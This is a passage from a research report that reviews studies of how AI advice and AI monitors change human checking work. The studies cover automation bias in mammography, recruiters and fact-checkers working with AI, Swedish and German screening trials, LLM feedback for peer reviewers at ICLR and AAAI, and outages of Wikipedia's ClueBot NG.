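The largest reported drops come from radiologists who received wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale for reporting how suspicious an image is. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

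| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The drop in accuracy is from mammograms with right suggestions to those with wrong ones, so it combines the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice. We can't tell from it how the same readers would have done with no suggestion.

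*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to false marks, and Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't.

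These studies measure only the harm from following a machine when it is wrong. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and an unaided person 80% of the time. Someone who always copies the machine will repeat all of its errors, which is the worst possible score for automation bias, but will be right 95% of the time instead of 80%. Judging whether a reviewer defers too much therefore requires looking at all the cases, including those where the reviewer overrides correct advice.

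### A better AI and a worse one

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the prediction that people make less effort as the machine improves. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, and asked each to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter worked either without AI or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI were told how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The figures below combine the control group's averages with his estimated effects.

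| Recruiter's AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| "Bad" | about 75% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| "Good" | about 85% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| "Perfect" | over 99% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% more time on each application than those with no AI, while those with the better AI spent about the same time as those with none. The simple version of Athey and colleagues' model predicts that effort is highest without AI and falls as the AI improves. Effort did fall between the weaker and better AI, but it wasn't highest without AI. The weaker AI seems to have added work, perhaps because recruiters checked its advice as well as the application. Recruiters in all groups clicked to reveal parts of an application about the same number of times.

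The accuracy results are less dramatic than the paper's title. Recruiters with the weaker AI were one point more accurate than those with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also took the recruiters' confidence into account, the difference was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Dell'Acqua also estimates that recruiters with the better AI were slightly more accurate than those with none, though not by a statistically significant margin. This doesn't support part of a claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

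The table also suggests a different problem, that recruiters overruled the AI too often. The better AI was right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters who had it followed about 74% of its recommendations and scored 74%. On this measure, they would have gained about 11 points by accepting every recommendation. Even recruiters who had a nearly perfect AI, and had been told so, lost about 15 points by overruling it.

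Dell'Acqua argues that people performed worse because they followed the better AI more often. He estimates that plain accuracy fell by 4 points, but the standard error is nearly 8, so the result is also compatible with a sizeable gain. The experiment gives decent evidence that a machine's quality changes how long people look, but much weaker evidence that an employer should buy a worse machine.

### Fact-checkers beside a language model

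Larger samples give a more precise estimate of lost effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct classification plus a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, and it had no web access. It gave a probability that each statement was true. The experimenters had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

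In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the verdict on every statement. From their answers, the experimenters worked out how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence and predicted how other arrangements would perform. They then tested five arrangements on a new group of participants, who judged 80,000 statements in total. In two of the five, the AI settled the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the AI settled as zero.

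| Arrangement | Human time per statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything, without the AI's verdict | 48 seconds | 68.9% |
| People judge everything, with the verdict | 45 seconds | 72.3% |
| People judge everything, with a verdict in three coarse levels | 45 seconds | 72.5% |
| AI settles confident cases; people judge the rest with the verdict | 20 seconds | 74.9% |
| AI settles confident cases; people judge the rest without it | 16 seconds | 74.7% |
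| AI judges everything | none | 73.3% |

Showing people the AI's verdict cut the time they spent by about 8%, their use of outside sources by 9% and their clicks on a search link by 11%. The verdict therefore replaced a small part of their own checking, but accuracy still rose by more than three points. Most of the reduction in effort was on statements the AI rated with high confidence, which is roughly where a manager would want people to save time. They spent seven seconds less on statements rated very likely true, but only one second less on those rated uncertain.

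Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the lost effort affected people's own judgement, apart from any help from the AI. The chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, but by 2.7 points on statements that the AI confidently rated false. The second figure matters more for oversight, because some of those statements are true and a person who has stopped checking won't catch the AI's mistake.

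They contrast the 9–11% drop in effort in the fact-checking experiment with a drop of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's. But the 40% is the difference between recruiters with the better AI and recruiters with the worse one, whereas the fact-checking figure is a comparison with people who had no AI. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, those with the better AI spent about 7% less time, and even that difference could be due to chance. The two experiments therefore agree quite well.

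The experiments also found that people overrule the machine too often. When GPT-4o was confident, participants did worse than they would have by copying it. This seems to be because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while giving the AI's verdict its proper weight would have added only 0.1.

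Professionals may err differently. In an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), each radiologist assessed the same cases with and without AI predictions. On a scale where 1 is the ideal weight, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.87. The fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and their own judgment 1.6. The radiologists therefore judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI far too little weight, and withholding its prediction improved accuracy on some cases. This does not necessarily contradict Dratsch and colleagues' results, because a reader can accept many of a machine's errors and still ignore much of its good advice.

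Human work fell most under a rule that let the AI settle the cases it was confident about. People then saw about 45% of the statements and spent about 44 seconds on each, much as before. Human time fell by more than half, and accuracy was 2.6 points higher than when people were shown every statement. Unaided people had checked every statement with 69% accuracy, so the AI replaced part of the human review and improved on a moderately good baseline. The remaining human review also helped, since the mixed arrangement was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone.

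That last margin is shrinking. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, web access and 5,000 of the statements, and it classified 86.4% correctly. They predict that people who saw its verdicts and judged every statement themselves would reach only 83.0%, and that the best division of statements between the model and people would reach 86.7%, with 13.9% going to people. These projections assume that people would respond to the new model's confidence as they did to the old one's. The highest achievable accuracy is also unclear, because the official answer turned out to be wrong or ambiguous in 12 of 20 cases where Sol disagreed with it.

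### Attempts to keep people alert

The simplest remedy is to hide the machine's verdict. In the fact-checking experiment, people worked about 8% longer when it was hidden, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 68.9%. Reducing the verdict to three levels did not noticeably change effort or accuracy. Hiding it only on the uncertain cases, while the AI settled the others, lowered accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points, so an organisation that values independent human judgement could have it on those cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

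An alternative is to ask people to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's, and the Scottish screening clinic did something similar. The evidence here on its benefits is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best statistical combination of people's stated probabilities and the AI's would have been 75.3% accurate, barely above the 74.9% of their best arrangement, but these people had already seen the AI's verdict when they answered. Participants who hadn't seen it gave answers that were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so a first opinion given blind might contribute more. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that people may exaggerate their answers if they know a system will combine them with a machine's.

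Two aviation experiments tested changes to the people doing the checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, under different instructions. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Adding a second person reduced neither. This is discouraging for a team with an AI monitor, because the human reviewer is supposed to catch what the monitor misses.

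Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The experimenters found this pattern only afterward, and conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never been there, which is a reason to distrust reviewers' own accounts of what they checked.

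Studies throughout this research use planted errors to measure attention, but that doesn't show that planted errors sustain it. To test this, researchers would need to compare one group that regularly meets planted errors and learns which ones it missed with another that doesn't, and then expose both to a new machine failure. Cymek and colleagues included a machine failure but gave no feedback, while Dell'Acqua gave all his recruiters the same early feedback. Neither Dell'Acqua nor Agarwal and colleagues varied pay for accuracy, which would be the obvious economic remedy for inattention.

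A deliberately weaker AI made recruiters spend longer on each application, but the effect seemed to fade within a job meant to take an hour. The weaker AI added about 12 seconds per application in the first 16 scored applications and about eight seconds in the last 16.

### From an hour's task to a year's work

Professionals who review alongside a monitor for months may become more or less complacent than these participants. The circuit-board task lasted about 90 minutes, and the median participant in the first fact-checking stage took 44 minutes, including training. People in a laboratory also tend to assume that someone is analysing their behaviour, so Cymek and colleagues expect social loafing to be stronger in ordinary workplaces. But a radiologist who misses a cancer has much more at stake than a student working for course credit, and has years of experience in recognising cancers.

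Problems are also far more common in experiments than in most real review. About a quarter of the circuit-board images contained a defect, and about a third of the Wikipedia statements were false. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined prevalence as part of their question and had radiologists read mammograms from a group in which half the women had cancer. Routine reading in the Scottish screening programme found cancer in about one woman in a hundred. Reviewers who see a problem every few minutes have a constant reminder to keep looking. Machine errors are unusually common in experiments too. A real reader would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms.

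An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show slow changes. For example, someone who joins a team that already has a monitor may never develop the skill that its longer-serving members had. Experimenters also don't halve the number of reviewers after a good quarter or double their workload, as a manager might.

These limits matter for companies that want to calculate in advance how much human review an AI agent needs. For reviews done after the agent has finished, *READY or Not* compares policies by replaying the agent's saved work. Replaying can show which answers a policy would send to a person, but researchers would have to observe reviewers at work to learn how carefully that person would read them in the sixth month.

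## Trials in cancer screening and scientific peer review

Breast radiologists and scientific peer reviewers have worked alongside AI in their ordinary jobs, in studies covering tens of thousands of cases. People already checked every item in both settings, so these studies provide little evidence about work that nobody used to review.

European breast screening is a hard test for automated monitoring because the existing human review is careful. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). European guidelines recommend this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, though several countries struggle to find enough readers. Software that replaces one radiologist has to make up for the loss of a trained person, and software added to both has to find something they both missed.

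Screening also gives researchers a separate count of what the checkers missed, which few organisations that use a monitor have. They can count interval cancers, which are diagnosed when a woman develops symptoms between a clear screening and the next one. The count is imperfect because some of these cancers start growing only after the screening, and some missed cancers grow so slowly that nobody notices them until the next round. Even double reading misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70–72% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

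### A Swedish trial that removed a reader

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's screening programme. The trial assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist instead of two read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

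| Outcome | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection and workload figures, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer figures, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the share of women correctly cleared. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had been less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical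 significance (p = 0.052). The recall rate was slightly higher with AI (2.2% against 2.0%), but the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with fewer readings. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves about 1.12, so a second radiologist read the mammograms of only about one woman in eight, those most likely to have cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that version 1.7 of the software, the one used in MASAI, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the Swedish images were similar, most women with a detectable cancer still had two human readers, who also had the software's advice. In the retrospective study, the software also gave the top score to 45% of interval cancers, so screening had cleared many images that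 the software rated highly suspicious.

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11 women, which could easily be chance. The trial aimed to rule out a substantially worse rate with fewer human readings, and it succeeded. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* also reports 21% fewer large interval cancers and 27% fewer of the non-luminal A subtypes, which tend to be more aggressive. These reductions are encouraging, but they are percentages of small numbers.

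AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or one for every seven extra cancers found. Some of the other six would presumably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women got earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The European position paper notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and cites this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but the next round of screening would be a better test, because fewer cancers should remain in that group if the AI mostly found them early.

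Overdiagnosis also affects the closest measure MASAI has of total oversight, which is the share of cancers found at screening rather than in the interval between screenings. That share was about 80% in the AI group and about 74% in the other group. Harmless cancers found at screening count as successes, so the true gain may be smaller than six points.

In the Scottish screening study, de Vries and colleagues simulated the removal of a reader and had to assume that the remaining radiologist would decide as before. The MASAI trial did not need this assumption because its radiologists worked under the new arrangement. The results don't show whether any of them read low-scoring images less carefully, but if some did, the results already include the harm, and it was not enough to raise the interval cancer rate.

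The trial also cannot separate the effect of removing readers from the effect of advising those who remained, because it had no group in which two radiologists read every image with the software's support. Such a group might have found even more cancers, but without the reduction in work. The trial followed the women for one screening interval, and radiologists might lose skill over a longer period, as research on colonoscopy gives some reason to fear.

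Hospitals decide how to use the saved time. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, suggested that radiologists could turn to other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waiting times. A hospital could also leave vacancies unfilled.

### A German study in which radiologists chose

The German PRAIM study kept two radiologists for each examination and let each decide whether to use AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the screenings of 461,818 women at 12 sites. They put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used image-viewing software with AI support, and for most women in that group only one reader did.

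The software helped by tagging about 57% of examinations as normal and by providing a "safety net" for those it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist therefore formed an opinion before seeing the alert, as in the arrangement the Scottish clinic ran live. In laboratory studies, radiologists who saw wrong suggestions from the start often followed them.

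After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The adjustment matters because radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before they chose which viewer to use. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images of a patient at once, and because a suspicious case was easier to discuss jointly if everyone had used the same viewer. As a result, the examinations read without AI contained more cancer to begin with, and an unadjusted comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

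Eisemann and colleagues call this a "severe selection bias" and changed their planned analysis because of it. They used simulations to look for a method that could correct the bias, and chose one that gives the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them normal.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
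|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers found and turned a 16% higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The adjustment may well be right, since some groups of radiologists used the AI viewer far more than others. But it can't account for anything else that led a radiologist to pick a viewer, such as how worrying an image looked at first glance. Eisemann and colleagues ran a check in which the AI should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from about −10% to +12%, so a moderate bias is still possible.

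The safety net gives some evidence that depends less on comparing the two groups. It showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them. Those reconsidered examinations led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which seems too strong because the other radiologist may have caught some of them. Still, the figure is close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 per 1,000, so the benefit is probably real.

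The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with this tag, while those in the comparison group found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. This difference would be expected if the tag made radiologists look less carefully, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain much of it, and the selection problem applies here too. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, the AI group would have missed about 16 cancers because of the tag, compared with up to 204 extra cancers that it found because of the alerts.

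Radiologists spent less time on the tagged examinations, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. The study recorded times only in the AI viewer, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the tag and how much from the images being easier. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, reading would have fallen by 57%, and the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls.

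Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in MASAI. About 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive cancer of the milk ducts that doesn't always progress. Data on interval cancers should help show how many of these diagnoses were useful, but the 2025 paper was published too early to include them. Employees of Vara, which makes the software, were among the paper's authors.

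Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that highlights suspicious areas on a mammogram, spread in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each image. It didn't replace any readers, but a large 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues found no measurable benefit from adding it. The German alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and only after a radiologist had judged the image normal, which may make radiologists more likely to take them seriously. The newer software is also much better at finding cancer, and a comparison across decades can't show which change mattered more.

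### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR

Scientific peer review also puts several people on each item, but nobody counts the errors they miss, and the reviewers often disagree. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. An AI reviewer therefore joins a process in which people already check the papers, but inconsistently, and researchers have no equivalent of the interval cancer rate in screening with which to measure whether it helped.

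Thakkar and colleagues ran an experiment at another AI conference, ICLR 2025, which received 11,603 papers and assigned about four reviewers to each. They built a system of five language models that commented on vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks in the reviews. They designed it to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see it, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

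The experiment randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the feedback, because it leaves out 3,521 selected reviews that received none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the share revised among all selected reviews would be 22%.

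The monitor supplemented human review by leading to slightly more human work in both the reviews and the discussion. Reviews selected for feedback gained 21 words on average before the authors saw them, and the others gained seven. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words. Authors then wrote responses 6% longer (855 words compared with 807), and the reviewers' replies grew from 110 to 116 words.

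It is less clear that the papers were checked better. Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues drew these reviews from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows what the feedback can achieve when people use it. Across the whole experiment, reviewers adopted 17.7% of the suggestions.

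Longer reviews don't necessarily reflect closer reading, either. In one example from Thakkar and colleagues, the system drafted two questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied them into the review word for word. The authors got a more useful comment, but the reviewer may not have looked at the paper again. Most of the system's feedback asked reviewers to make their comments more specific. It rarely pointed out misunderstandings because it had to be certain and quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

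Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. This comparison is weak evidence about review quality, since a better review could lead to acceptance or rejection. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the feedback was meant to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against a paper.

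Reviewers had little opportunity to slacken, because they had already written their reviews when the feedback arrived. If the service became routine, however, reviewers who expected prompts for more detail could submit rougher first versions and wait for the feedback. A four-week experiment that randomised individual reviews can't detect such a change, because reviewers in both groups would have had the same expectations.

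### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

The AAAI-26 conference went further and had an AI system review the papers themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and the conference did not replace any human reviewers. The system produced all of the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper, using computing credits donated by OpenAI.

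Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was on identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews put too much weight on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own.

The answers from committee members, who include the reviewers and the senior members above them, are more relevant to oversight. About 47% thought the AI review raised problems that people would have struggled to spot, and 49% thought it missed points that a person would probably have noticed. But only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it did not.

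These answers fit together if many of the AI's concerns were valid but minor. Committee members may also have set aside some serious ones. In the formula for double checking, a monitor's correct flag adds nothing unless people uphold it, and we can't tell from the survey how many of the AI's correct criticisms people dismissed. A low share of changed minds isn't necessarily bad, since most second opinions on most papers probably shouldn't change anyone's mind. The Scottish screening check changed few decisions but was still useful, which researchers could judge because they knew which women had cancer.

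Biswas and colleagues tested an automated review system on 783 altered papers, which they made by planting errors in published papers, such as a flaw in the evaluation or an overstated claim. The full system identified 64% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for a language model given a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on those that affect a paper's significance (45%). No human reviewers took the same test, so the system's detection rate can't be compared with that of the human review it would add to or replace.

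The pilot's most serious limitation for this question is that every paper got an AI review. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether human reviewers wrote less or read less carefully because an AI was also reviewing. The conference kept the same number of human reviews but couldn't guarantee their depth. Some survey respondents feared that relying on such tools would erode reviewing skill over time. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer it.

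### What AI reviewers add to a human panel

An expert can judge after the fact whether a criticism is right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Some criticisms came from the journals' official human reviews. The rest came from three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each of which could make at most five criticisms per paper. The scientists spent 469 hours on the task.

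The scientists rated each criticism for correctness, significance and evidence. On average, 60.0% of the GPT-5.2 reviewer's criticisms of a paper passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer they judged best on that paper. The other two AI reviewers were about level with the best human. All three AI reviewers were correct less often than the best human (82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92%), but their correct criticisms were more likely to be significant.

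Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% matched nothing in the human reviews. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% passed all three tests. Some came from checks that people tend to skip, such as comparing a paper's source code with its text. One scientist said they didn't do this regularly because it would take too long. Even a paper with three expert reviewers can therefore contain material that nobody has inspected.

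The AI reviewers' characteristic mistakes came from a lack of context. Their reviews included demands that are not normal in the field, such as the public release of calibration data that particle physicists keep within their collaborations. They also listed material as missing when it was in the paper. An editor or author has to spend time on such criticisms before dismissing them.

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues used a language model to compare pairs of criticisms from different reviewers, counting two as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Pairs from two humans were similar 3.4% of the time, pairs from a human and an AI 5.1% of the time, and pairs from two AIs about 21% of the time. An AI's criticisms therefore differ from a human's almost as much as another human's do, but a second AI mostly repeats the first. The problem of shared blind spots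 is much worse here between two AIs than between an AI and a human.

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them. However, they also compared panels of three on 53 of the papers, and their first recommendation is a panel of two humans and one AI, which replaces one person. The table below gives averages per paper. "Useful" criticisms are those that passed all three tests.

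| Panel | Criticisms | Useful criticisms | Useful criticisms that no one else on the panel raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

The recommendation relies on the last column, which shows no loss from replacing one human reviewer with an AI. But that column excludes useful criticisms that two reviewers share, even though the paper's authors still receive them. This understates the value of panels whose members agree, probably most of all the panel of three AIs. When all useful criticisms are counted, replacing one human with an AI yields 1.3 fewer per paper, though some of those may be repeats, and part of the difference comes from the AI's limit of five criticisms. Counting each distinct useful criticism once would come closer to measuring total oversight.

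Kim and colleagues' conclusion seems to favour adding an AI to three human reviewers, but they did not simulate that arrangement. Their other figures allow a rough estimate of what the AI would add. An AI review made 4.2 criticisms on average, about 26% of those were new, and about 48% of the new ones were useful, which comes to about half a useful new criticism per paper. Each member of the all-human panel raised about 1.3 useful criticisms that the other two did not, so an additional AI seems to add less than a person does. But an AI review costs less than a dollar at AAAI's prices, and the only time it takes from people is the time they spend reading it.

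All of the papers in the study were eventually published, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would help editors reject a bad one. The panels are also simulations that use human reviews as the journals received them. A scientist who knew that one of the other two reviewers was a machine might write a different review.

### Replacing a reader or adding one

The ScreenTrustCAD screening study tested both replacement and addition against reading by two radiologists. Software and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann and colleagues. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes adding the software to two radiologists who couldn't see its results. Any examination that the software scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even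 if neither radiologist had picked it out. This also did better than two radiologists alone. A programme with enough radiologists could reasonably add software as a third reader, and one with too few could use it in place of a radiologist without expecting to find fewer cancers.

The evidence for replacing a human check in screening is stronger than the evidence for adding an AI check in peer review, even though adding a check sounds more cautious. The Swedish researchers decided in advance which women would lose a second reader, kept at least one radiologist on every image, and then counted the cancers missed in each group. The conferences limited the possible harm by keeping all their human reviewers, but they measured revisions, length and opinions, which can't show whether fewer flawed papers were accepted.

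A conference could run a closer equivalent of the Swedish trial by randomly assigning papers to three human reviewers, to three humans and an AI, or to two humans and an AI, and comparing how many known errors each panel finds. The organizers could plant the errors using Biswas and colleagues' method, provided that the human reviewers agree to take part and can't tell which papers contain them.

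## What happened when automated monitors were switched on or off

The Swedish screening trial decided at random who got a monitor, but few organisations do. Researchers can also learn what a monitor does when it breaks down, reaches one district months before another, or can't cover part of its area because the weather changes, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. After an outage, they can compare the work done while the monitor was down with the work done just before and after. In a staggered rollout, they can compare places that have just received the monitor with places that haven't, which cancels out anything that affects all of them alike. When there is a chance gap in coverage, they can compare similar places that the monitor did and didn't cover. The weak point is usually the timing. For example, if a city installs sensors first where crime is already rising, the effects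 of that rise will seem to come from the sensors.

### When the machine was absent

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and some people vandalise it. By 2011, the English-language edition had several overlapping checks against vandalism. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied what happened to these checks when ClueBot NG, one of the most prolific anti-vandalism bots, went down. This happened four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger describes the remaining reviewers as other bots, people using software tools, and people working without such tools.

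The time it took to revert (undo) an edit almost doubled during the outages. The remaining reviewers reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made while the bot was down, but they eventually got to the rest. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that others took over the bot's work but did it far more slowly.

So Wikipedia had spare capacity for review, and the bot had been doing work that others would have done without it. This is at least partly substitution by the report's definition. The delay did little lasting damage because vandalism is easy to undo, and the main harm was that more readers saw it. The same delay would be much worse for a monitor that stops payments or data deletions, because finding the problem a day later may not help.

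The outages don't show that the bot had made people less watchful. A bot can revert an edit almost at once, so losing it would raise the average time to revert even if every volunteer worked as before. To find out whether volunteers had become less watchful, we would need to know how quickly they reverted vandalism before the bot existed. Other bots may also have done some of the replacement work. And volunteers who made an extra effort for a week or two might not have kept it up for a year.

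Colonoscopy provides a more direct test of what people can do without AI. During the procedure, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can point out suspected growths as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

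*AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, by Reiss, describes a study of four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still performed some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI, either in the three months before its introduction or in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the 95% confidence interval for this drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The true drop could therefore be anywhere from slight to very large, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

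The figures count all patients, not just those who had an adenoma, so they aren't detection rates in the sense used elsewhere in this report. They would also fall if the later patients were healthier. Age matters because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. When the analysis adjusted for age and sex, the odds were still 31% lower after the doctors had used AI.

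### Lost skill or something else

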